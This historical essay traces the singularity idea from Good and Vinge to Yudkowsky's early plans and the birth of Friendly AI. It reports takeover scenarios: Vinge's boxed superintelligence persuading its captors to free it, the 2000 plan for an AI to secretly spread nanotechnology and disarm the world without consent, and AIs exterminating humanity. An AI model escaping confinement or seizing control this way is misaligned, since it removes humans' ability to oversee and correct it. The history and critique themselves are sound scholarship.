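# From hoping for the singularity to warning of AI catastrophe: how AI safety left its first name behind

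## What the singularity meant, and why it was called a religion

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and people can no longer predict the future from the past. Part of today's AI safety movement began among people who wanted to reach that point as fast as possible. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist who helped found a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. He called people like himself singularitarians, meaning people who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work towards it. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Yudkowsky wants to halt the work he once hoped to speed up.

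Critics have long called belief in the Singularity a religion for people who like computers. Whether that description was ever accurate, and whether it applies to people who expect a catastrophe, depends on what the believers believed. Most of their beliefs come from two short texts, one from 1965 and one from 1993.

### Good's last invention

Irving John Good, a British statistician, set out the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the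 first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of the later history of AI safety is about this condition, but an online collection of his sayings cuts the sentence off just before it.

A machine that beats humans at everything is by definition better at designing machines, but the argument gives no reason to think that anyone can build the first one. It also doesn't show that each round of redesign gains as much as the one before. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get smarter, the explosion slows and stops.

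Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, most likely out of vast artificial neural circuitry. He was also hopeful, if rather desperately so, and wrote in the paper's first sentence that human survival depends on building the machine early. *The last invention*, an essay on the blog Rough Type, connects that sentence to the threat of nuclear war at the time. On this view, the machine would rescue people from a danger they already faced.

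### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, named the idea. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and then in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to the quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He took the image from black holes, at whose centre the known laws of physics fail. Vinge thought writers would similarly be unable to imagine a story set after superhuman minds arrived.

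The standard citation for the singularity is a talk Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. To keep readers from counting the thirty years from a later date, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now.

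He saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended on the steady growth of computer hardware. He argued by analogy that the change would be sudden. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can simulate a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans had left other animals.

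Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and feared it, the economic and military advantage of each step in automation would push somebody to take it. He also thought that locking the machine up would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. (At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner.) Sooner or later the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Nor did he expect built-in rules to work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

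Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad" and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He did not think extinction was the most frightening one. Superhuman minds might keep human-level minds as components, the way people keep working animals. The same essay also raises the possibility of immortality and a golden age, but Vinge had trouble separating the good outcomes from the bad. He reasoned that a mind that lives forever must keep growing, and that once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. He ended by doubting that good and evil were the right terms for such a world.

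Vinge thought the singularity could bring bliss or doom, though readers may remember him for predicting only one. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work behind it, and nothing would ever wake up.

### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people were using "Singularity" for several incompatible ideas. Yudkowsky sorted them in a 2007 post for the Singularity Institute's blog, giving a modest core claim and a strong one for each.

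Accelerating change is the version held by Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). On this view, people use technology to build better technology, so progress speeds up, and anyone who expects the next decades to resemble the last ones will be wrong. The strong form adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil extends curves of this kind, and LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, gives his date for the Singularity as 2045.

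The event horizon is the original meaning, and it is Vinge's. Once minds smarter than ours exist, the future becomes stranger than anything we can work out, and in the strong form wholly unpredictable. Yudkowsky's example is the IBM chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it will move, you would have to play as well as it does. A debate on the Extropians mailing list had already produced a good objection to the strong form (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The Extropians were transhumanists, people who think that humans should use technology to go beyond limits such as ageing and death. The objection is that lesser minds can get some things right about greater ones. Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing about people and still does well to flee from them.

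Good's version of the singularity is the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky called himself an advocate of it too. For example, people with computers wired to their brains would use their improved brains to design better wiring, then repeat the process. The strong claim, which borrows an idea from nuclear physics, is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement yields about ten in all and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred, and the rounds keep growing. In 2007 nobody had measured whether the number was above or below one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses a more detailed version of the argument, with separate loops for AI improving software, chip technology and chip production.

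Yudkowsky complained that the strong claims contradict one another, even though the three core claims are mutually supportive. For example, extrapolating Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, conflicts with the event horizon claim that nobody can predict what happens after that point. It also assumes a steady pace of progress, which conflicts with the intelligence explosion claim that progress will leap ahead.

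He was partly responsible for the confusion. In a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, he recalled a calculation that he and others had half-seriously made. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and then AIs running on those computers take over the research. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The series adds up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. That is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and people confused it with Vinge's. In the letter he favored Vinge's meaning, which the rest of this report uses unless it says otherwise.

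### The rapture of the nerds

In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky also gave a fourth meaning of "singularity," in the voice of someone who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. This speaker says that some crazy nerds think an unspecified huge nerd thing is about to happen, and calls it "geek religion."

He already had this worry in November 1996. In a message that Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted in a reply on the Extropians' list, he advised against using the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because they were packaging the idea of the Singularity, "not the cult phenomenon". The advice did not help much. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens by pairing him with a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as two smart people with preposterous beliefs.

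The phrase that stuck was "the rapture of the nerds", a reference to the moment when many American evangelicals believe Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. It goes back at least to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character says "the Rapture for nerds", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry. Shalizi quoted the same wording in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999). MacLeod may not have coined it, since his fellow novelist Charles Stross recalled in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion, that MacLeod said he had got it elsewhere.

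The salvation critique is the charge that belief in the Singularity is a religious hope of deliverance expressed in technical terms. In the places where the critique became popular, hardly anyone has argued it at length. It appears mostly in jokes, asides and book reviews, and several of the people who made the jokes had written Singularity fiction themselves. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" in the 2012 discussion and thought that uploading to an AI heaven would be kind of cool. Damien Broderick, who wrote a sympathetic book about the Singularity, also used religious language when he wondered about a "secular mix" of the Apocalypse and the Second Coming (Broderick, 2012).

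The critique is hard to test as a joke, but it contains at least six claims, some of which could be true while others are false. We grouped what critics say into these six claims ourselves, and no critic named here makes all of them.

1. The present order of the world ends soon. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* finds that many texts treat the Singularity as an event of almost eschatological proportions, which is to say as the end of the world in the religious sense. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, supplies a family tree. The wish to transform human life completely is ancient, and before the Enlightenment it found expression only in religious millennialism (the expectation of a new age that sweeps away the old), magical medicine and spiritual practices.

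2. A power above humanity decides everything. The believers are more quotable on this than their critics. Good expected man to build "the deus ex machina in his own image", and Vinge closed his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has outgrown our comprehension. The nearest thing to a critic is a writer in the *New Yorker* in 2011, whom the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, and who heard accents "both ominous and worshipful" in Kurzweil's talk of the Singularity. That is a jab at a tone of voice, and it leaves most of the claim unsaid.

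3. This power delivers people from death and suffering. Here the critic is Cory Doctorow, Stross's co-author, in a piece about Kurzweil on a site of the Lifeboat Foundation. He could not decide whether the Singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief, but it had all the trappings of the first: the flesh sloughs away and the consciousness ascends to an immortal and pure state.

4. A small group knows what is coming and prepares for it. Doctorow's version has an entrance requirement, for only those who live right, in a just society, will live to see the moment. An anonymous writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* had mocked the attitude in 1994 as an illness. The afflicted talk excitedly about the Singularity and explain how pointless it is to work in "doomed" fields such as microelectronics.

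5. People hold the belief because it consoles them. Stross, in CodeProject's repost of *Three arguments against the singularity*, offers a short version of his own view: "Santa Claus doesn't exist." Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, went after the timing. People who predict a very utopian future, he said in a remark that a participant in the 2012 discussion with Stross quoted, always predict that it will come before they die.

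6. The dates slip, and nothing counts against the belief. Vinge reports the first half of this against himself. The writer Charles Platt had told him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, and it was in reply to Platt that Vinge committed himself to the years 2005 to 2030. The second half comes closest to a complaint by the economist Robin Hanson, who was not talking about religion. In the 1998 debate Hanson tried to pin down what Vinge was claiming, and Vinge answered with two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the progress that follows will be harder to understand than any before. He also ranked "no Singularity" second among the outcomes he thought likely. Hanson gave up. As far as he could tell, the concept meant only that big changes will come when superhumans do, and Vinge's dramatic opinions about how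 soon and how fast were no part of it.

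## 1996 to 2001: the plan to reach the singularity as fast as possible

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, announced two pages he had put on the web in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list (Yudkowsky, 1996). One was a guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day. The other was an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which tried to convey how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be and how futile it was to discuss life after they arrived. Its "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

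The announcement is more reliable evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 1996 than the essay is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could not find a version of the essay from before 2000, and by then Yudkowsky had added links to an institute that did not exist when he first wrote it.

Yudkowsky was willing to hurry towards something nobody could understand because he saw it as an "interim" goal. He later gave his reasoning in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He argued that nearly everyone in history, including his earlier selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because they had not yet met the arguments that would have corrected them. He assumed he was in the same position, so the best thing to do for now was to create a mind that could work out what was worth doing. The argument also depends on the mind acting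 on what it finds, and for a time Yudkowsky was sure that a superintelligence would be highly ethical.

Within two weeks, Yudkowsky was answering a charge of "Singularity-worship" from someone on the list who also wanted a posthuman future, but thought it would take hard work and that there was no heaven. He replied that nobody could accuse him of lying idle, since he had just published a practical guide. He added that if his critics thought the Singularity would solve every problem and leave people with nothing to do, that reflected more on them than on him.

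### How a machine would overtake its makers

The hurry made sense only if an AI could get past human level without much further help from people. Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, was sure that somebody would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that drastically superintelligent machines would immediately follow. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised and tried to answer it.

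His answer concerned a "seed AI", an AI that starts out less capable than a human and is built to redesign itself. He related its intelligence to its power, meaning the computing hardware available to it, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. The AI uses its intelligence to rewrite its own code to be more efficient. Hardware stays roughly fixed for months at a time, so growth depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence brings. As in the nuclear analogy, the process sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large. Otherwise the AI gets stuck.

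Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would get stuck early, when it could speed up code but did not yet understand the overall design of its own program. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had this limitation, since it could not program new subject areas for itself. Once an AI got past that point, Yudkowsky expected it to pass the human level quickly and go well beyond it.

Yudkowsky then strengthened More's objection by noting that all humans have about the same intelligence, perhaps because every mind gets stuck at that level. He replied that human brains do not redesign themselves. Genes direct their wiring, so the human level may only be the limit of that much simpler process. This is a fair reply, but it only removes a reason to expect a barrier and doesn't show that there isn't one. On the page, which is subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", he conceded several times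 that More could be right and that an AI might stay at human level for years, though he put the upper limit at ten.

### From a programming language to the end of death

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky turned the guesses into a plan. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the message announcing it, summarised the plan as using open-source AI (software whose code anyone may read, use and improve) to start an AI industry and so reach the Singularity. The target date was 2010 if work began soon. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called 2005 preferable, and in it Yudkowsky said he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan.

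Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think a single team could afford to program a mind. He planned to get other people to do most of the work by giving them software that would be useful long before it was intelligent.

The first product would be Flare, a programming language in which programs and data share one format that other software can easily read and annotate. Flare was not strictly necessary at the start, but it was easier to explain than AI and would attract volunteers. At that point it consisted of half a megabyte of notes.

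Aicore, an open-source architecture for AI, would come alongside it. Programmers would write modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis, and the core would supply general skills like planning and prediction. The first big market would be programming itself. People have a visual cortex but no equivalent for code, so Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. By his figure, information technology made up half of capital spending in the United States, and an AI that made software noticeably cheaper to write could pay for a whole industry. The work would also give the AI practice at programming, the subject a self-improving AI most needs to understand.

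After some years, the modules for understanding programs could translate between any language and raw machine code, which would let the AI read and optimise every part of itself. A research project would turn the best version of Aicore into a true seed AI, which Yudkowsky called Elisson. Its makers would explain every aspect of Elisson, including the reasons for its design, in a form it could understand and change.

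The last stage is called "Transcendence". When Elisson showed enough promise, the team would quietly rent the best supercomputer available for a few days, at a cost of perhaps a couple of million dollars. The AI would then take over leading the effort. Using a small laboratory in the institute's basement, it would develop full nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky expected this to take a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. The machines would spread in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, after which the roughly 150,000 human deaths per day would stop.

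He wanted about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so the project could survive for three years. That would pay for one programmer to work on Flare and for himself to work on Aicore. A non-profit, the "Singularity Institute", would receive the money, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of it. He allowed four years to get a substantial number of users and six for everything after that. He called these times wild guesses and admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was a touch unrealistic.

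The plan did not involve asking for the public's consent. He thought the easiest path was one on which politicians left the project alone and opponents of technology were busy worrying about something else. He doubted this would last, so he also planned for opposition. He thought the project should keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or even China. If governments banned AI outright, the project might have to go underground. He raised the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out but called it somewhat moot, because everyone would find out sooner or later.

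### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky kept a list of "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) dates, his estimates of when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort to speed it up. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He had put nanotechnology at 2012, but had recently moved it to 2010 or earlier after a run of reported breakthroughs and large investments. On these estimates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. He thought a determined effort could close that gap, but that nobody could bring uploading forward by thirty years.

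Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology because he thought nanotechnology would soon lead to a war that might kill everyone. His main reason, which he had given on the Extropians' list in September 1999, was that whoever struck first with nanotechnology could conceivably wipe out all the others, whereas people can gang up on whoever starts ordinary violence. He argued that whoever got the technology first had a duty to stop it spreading by any means necessary. He even said that if Zyvex, a company working on nanotechnology, got there first, he would favour its immediately conquering the world.

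A list member who worked for a chip designer found this absurd. He wrote that new hardware does not fill the world with death machines in a few days, because the software to use it comes years later. Yudkowsky answered that slow progress was what frightened him, because it would give rivals time to arm themselves.

The fear is understandable, but he gave little support for it, even though it set the whole timetable. He named a few papers and a mailing-list discussion that had convinced him. He also wrote in the plan that he found it difficult to visualise the descent into chaos, and that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would last. He called the CRNS dates "just my numbers".

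Yudkowsky's example of how to choose between two actions also doesn't treat a Singularity that kills everyone as a separate outcome. He proposed multiplying the probability of each future by its value and adding up the results. In the example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with 50%, while the other leads to war with 20% and to the Singularity with 45%. If every other future counts as zero, the second action is better as long as the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. He never ran such sums with real values and used them only as a guide to thinking. The plan's definition of success has a similar omission. The goal was at least one transhuman powerful enough to prevent catastrophe and take the next step, and failure was any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System and so prevented the Singularity.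 Read literally, an AI that exterminated humanity and carried on by itself would not be a failure, though Yudkowsky added that billions of deaths would probably count as a partial one.

### Principles for friends of the Singularity

Yudkowsky published the *Principles* on the same day as the plan, 1 January 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Extropians already had a similar text, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), which set out what More called a specific brand of transhumanist thinking. Yudkowsky wanted one for people who worked towards the Singularity rather than merely believed in it. He said that his principles were not articles of faith and that nobody would lose their status by rejecting most of them.

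The extended edition of the *Principles* has a revision date of 19 April 2001, so it mixes two stages of Yudkowsky's thinking. He had already told the Extropians' list in October 2000 that the text needed revision. On 18 April 2001, he released a draft of a long work on Friendly AI, his name for an AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity. The passages in the *Principles* that mention Friendly AI probably reflect his views of 2001. The argument against banning technology is older, because he had made it on the list in 1999. Other passages could belong to either stage.

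Ultratechnology is one of the four principles he treated as part of the definition. Under this principle, the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology. He distinguished technology, which people use by pressing a button, from magic, which they use by chanting a spell. He also said the Singularity was not destiny, since it would happen only if people made it happen. Anyone who identified it with a religion's Apocalypse was welcome to help, but should ideally mention this at most once. He said that those who wanted to bring about Armageddon as such should call themselves Armageddonists.

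The rule was partly about public relations. Yudkowsky expected "a lot of loonies" if the movement went public, and he wanted to protect the word's reputation. The rule excludes prayer and prophecy as methods, but it has no bearing on whether the hope itself resembles a religious one, which is the main subject of the salvation critique.

**Apotheosis** is the hope that every human being might live forever and keep growing in mind and strength of personality, and that cruelty, poverty, old age and a long list of other evils might end. Yudkowsky insisted that this was possible but could never be promised. He also wrote that because he was trying to end all of these evils, he could look any sufferer in the eye and felt none of the usual background guilt of a comfortable life. "It's a nice feeling", he added. Critics who say that people believe in the Singularity because it consoles them could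 quote this in support, although a belief can be consoling and still be true.

But he rejected the idea of a chosen few. Another defining principle, Globalism, required singularitarians to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. They could seek godhood if they believed it was open to everyone, or believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity as long as they expected it to kill them too.

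**Nonsuppression** is the principle that singularitarians should not try to ban or regulate technologies they consider dangerous. It came out of an argument about nanotechnology. In September 1999 Edwin Evans, a member of the Extropians' list, suggested that governments might postpone the disaster by outlawing the key devices. Yudkowsky (1999) argued against this in *Principle of Nonsuppression*. Some people feared nanotechnology and wanted AI, while others feared AI and wanted nanotechnology, so he thought each side would sabotage the other. He argued that bans would also hand the technology to rogue states, or push AI projects into secrecy, where the public could not supervise them or correct their mistakes. He also expected that a politician frightened enough to pass a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would soon notice AI and regulate that too.

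Another member, posting as den Otter, wanted AI research watched and if necessary curbed, and argued that suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea. Yudkowsky agreed, but narrowed his claim to say that governments should stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they exist, while trying to stop people from inventing them only does more damage. In the *Principles* he added the ethical argument that he could not presume to know better than the people developing a technology he considered dangerous. That modesty is surprising given the plan for an AI that would disarm the world without asking anyone.

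### Why the danger did not change the plan

Yudkowsky had thought about AI killing people. In the *Principles* he described a common scenario in which superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and break people up for spare atoms. In the plan he wanted later versions of Aicore to have a safe system of goals before they had any real chance of taking off.

Others in the movement put the danger higher. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated text that must be from 2000 or later, Worley wrote that the chances of the Singularity going wrong were high. If people produced such an AI today, he wrote, it would very likely be "unFriendly, dumb, or evil". He still rejected delay because he thought the research that brings the Singularity closer also makes it safer. That would be a good argument if safety kept pace with everything else. Worley expected the odds to improve within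 a few years, but the only reason he gave was the expected arrival of Friendly AI. He wanted scared readers to help make the work safe instead of blocking it.

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer under **Solidarity**. He argued that over a thousand years somebody is bound to create an AI or re-engineer a brain, whatever the safeguards, and that people can only choose whether a superweapon or a superintelligence comes first. He preferred a superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience, whereas a weapon is blindly destructive.

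Delay would not change those two options, and in the meantime living people would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way. The coercion needed for a long delay would also do harm by driving the key technologies into secret projects run by rogue states or terrorists.

He then considered the worst case, in which we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He thought even this "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, might be a goal that all of humanity could share, since it seemed less pointless to die creating something better than to die of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He did not find the prospect attractive, but he thought it might still be the best option.

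Together, these arguments leave very little that could count against the plan. A higher chance of a lethal AI is a reason to slow down only if slowing down could lead to a better outcome, and he had already ruled that out. The arguments depend mostly on two premises, that a ban on research can never hold for long and that nanotechnological war is close. Someone who thinks that a delay of thirty years is possible, or that nanotechnology is far off, can accept almost everything else he wrote and conclude that there is plenty of time to be careful. The Shiva-Singularity requires a third premise, that the machine which replaces us would be "something better", which excludes an AI that turns the world into something worthless.

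Yudkowsky also could not explain why the skies look empty. If creating superintelligence is a natural stage for any intelligent species, some older species should have reached it and spread through the universe, including to Earth. He wrote that he could not think of any outcome, from complete success to complete fizzle, that was consistent with empty skies. He still held that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

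### The Singularity Institute

The plan called for a founder with charisma and organisational talent, and Yudkowsky was sure he was the wrong person. He wanted to write the AI, and asked readers who had such a founder in mind to get in touch. He nevertheless co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute could accept donations as a tax-exempt charity from April 2001.

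By September 2000 Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought that a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had assumed, so the institute might not need an industry to support it. The institute had no plans to develop the AI as open source, and a private research team would design it in three stages. The team would not necessarily work in secret, but this change gave up some of the outside scrutiny that Yudkowsky had cited a year earlier as a reason not to ban AI. Flare survived as a separate project, which the institute launched in July 2001 and cancelled in 2003.

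In its annual tax filings, the institute first stated its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it kept that wording until 2006. The goal of self-improving AI came from the plan, but "Friendly" was newer. Because organisations file the form after the year it covers, the word may reflect the founders' thinking in 2001 more than in July 2000.

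## 1997 to 2004: how Yudkowsky came to see the plan as lethal

The word "Friendly" in the institute's stated purpose goes back to a doubt that Yudkowsky had in 2000. He needed about two more years to see how much of the plan it undermined. He told the story himself in September 2008, in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog where he and Robin Hanson both wrote. In the posts he treats his earlier selves as other people and gives each one a year, so that "Eliezer1997" is sure of things that "Eliezer2001" has begun to question. (In a later edited version, readers will find "intelligence explosion" in places where the 2008 text had "Singularity".)

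Yudkowsky gave good reasons not to rely too heavily on these posts. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he wrote that he was unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He also could not bear to reread his old writing. He was telling the story to teach the blog's readers how a clever person goes wrong, which favours simple mistakes with clear lessons. But enough of his old writing survives to check parts of the story.

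### An argument that could not lose

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky traced the mistake back to his parents, who used to tell him, for example when he questioned Judaism, that experience mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When someone later objected that being clever has nothing to do with being good, and asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took this for the same kind of denial. Working out his own ethics had taken a lot of thought, and nobody could explain a moral puzzle to a chimpanzee. He reasoned that more intelligence should bring more morality, and that a superintelligence should be supermoral.

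By 1997 Yudkowsky wanted an argument more rigorous than an intuition. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructed from memory the one he came up with. It starts from the premise that nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, every outcome has zero value and no action is better than any other. If it does have one, people have failed to agree on it for 2,500 years, so the question is probably too hard for them, but a superintelligence could answer it and would act on the answer. He concluded that there was no case against building one either way.

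The formal-looking part used expected utility, the probability-weighted sum he later used to compare the Singularity with a nanotechnological war. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning and *V* the good an action does if life has one. The action's expected value is *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0. The second term is zero for every action, so it drops out when comparing actions. Even someone who puts *p* at 1% should therefore act as if life were known to have a meaning.

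Yudkowsky argued that anyone who said the machine would wipe out humanity had to mean either that this was the right thing to do, which he saw no reason to believe, or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong either.

According to an old objection, nobody can get an "ought" out of pure logic, because "ought" statements only follow from other "ought" statements. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning was flawed because it would also imply that nothing could exist, since real things only come from other real things. He grouped morality with existence and consciousness as three "hard problems" that were probably connected, lay outside human concepts and might need new physics. His own confusion about morality therefore gave him another reason to build the machine quickly.

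The reconstruction is probably fair, because the "interim" reasoning of the *Principles* has the same shape.

### A new reason for the old plan

As a boy, Yudkowsky had learned to distrust anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He assumed they wanted either easy applause or a pretext for regulation. *Raised in Technophilia* dates his first doubts about this attitude to 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology. Some fellow enthusiasts argued that defending against it would be easy, and talked about unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not stand up to a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been beating defence since 1945.

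By the end of the debate, Yudkowsky had noticed, apparently for the first time, that all intelligent life from Earth could die out. Until then he had thought only individual lives were at stake. He worked out that he had missed this possibility because he was too attached to the benefits he expected and had flinched from the idea of extinction.

Yudkowsky then barely changed his plan. He decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, so everyone should develop AI as fast as possible, which he had already been planning to do.

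The surviving messages support him on this. His "Interim Meaning Of Life" of November 1996 predates the debate, and by September 1999 nanotechnological war was his main reason for hurrying. A reason found after the conclusion can still be sound, but finding it in that order may explain why he asked for so little evidence that such a war was close.

### What would Brian Atkins want?

Yudkowsky's doubt in 2000 looked much smaller. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled wondering whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life was meaningless.

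He could dismiss this on his own premises, because if nothing is right, then it isn't particularly right to respect what people prefer. But he also believed that nobody had a good reason to fight over the Singularity, because a machine that did the right thing would be in everyone's interest. People who wanted to live even if life had no meaning would have such a reason, since they could back a rival project that promised to respect that wish. Yudkowsky thought Brian Atkins, the co-founder who was paying for the institute, was probably one of them, and did not want him to fund something he would regret.

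To fix this gap in his plan, Yudkowsky asked how a programmer could give a superintelligence a morality to fall back on if it did not find one for itself. He later thought that the question mattered, whatever his motives for asking it, because it made him think for the first time about goals as something people write into a machine, without relying on a mysterious rightness to fill in the details.

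The patch grew into the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which applied the idea of Friendly AI to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Because such an AI might improve itself far past the human level, Yudkowsky argued that designers could not rely on it staying limited or believing something false, and should assume they could not restrain it by force.

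The programmers also couldn't list the right action for every situation. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. He wanted an AI that could in principle do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong.

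He also discussed an example that became common in later warnings. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone. Yudkowsky attributed the example to an imagined sceptic and was fairly relaxed about it. He wrote that it shocks an audience only because everyone in it can tell the behaviour is unfriendly, and that if an AI fully understood the judgement they were using, its design might not need compromises.

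That reply covers only what the machine understands. It doesn't explain why the machine would care, although much of the rest of the work is about designing its goals so that it would.

At the time he saw all this as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he wrote that the fallback let him admit a 10% chance, and then a 20% chance, that his old argument was wrong, without the whole enterprise collapsing. It also meant he never had to stop and rethink. He gave up on building AI as a huge open-source project, but he still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had the money, and he still repeated his arguments against government control. In the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*, for example, under the chapter on policy, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology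 altogether) with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus.

Yudkowsky's account exaggerates how blind he had been to the danger. He wrote in 2008 that he had formed his strategies of 1996 to 2000 "in the total absence" of Friendly AI as a consideration, assuming that any step towards superintelligence was purely good. But the January 2000 plan already called for a safe goal system in later versions of Aicore. He had seen some danger but had not treated it as a possible reason not to go ahead.

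### Late 2002

By Yudkowsky's account, the break came from a science-fiction story he never finished. He had recently written a long chapter on how natural selection produced human intelligence. Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, remarked that Yudkowsky's proposed AI looked a lot like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind was probably too hard for human engineers to build.

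The story involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, with no mind behind it. If the effect forced C, it also forced B, which leads to C, and A, which leads to B. Until then Yudkowsky had thought in terms of two opposites, blind evolution and intelligent foresight. This effect was neither, so he asked what all three had in common. He concluded that each one narrows the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

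The change of vocabulary mattered to Yudkowsky because he thought the old terms had hidden the problem. When people hear that an AI has a "goal", they picture someone who wants something and who might question whether the goal is wise, or notice that it isn't what the programmers meant. They wouldn't expect this of a physical effect that just makes one outcome happen.

He now pictured a mechanism with two main parts, a model that links each possible action to its likely outcomes and a utility function that scores every outcome. The machine takes the action with the best expected score. Making it more intelligent improves the model, so it gets better at steering towards high-scoring outcomes, but the scores stay the same. With a different utility function, the same machine would steer towards different outcomes.

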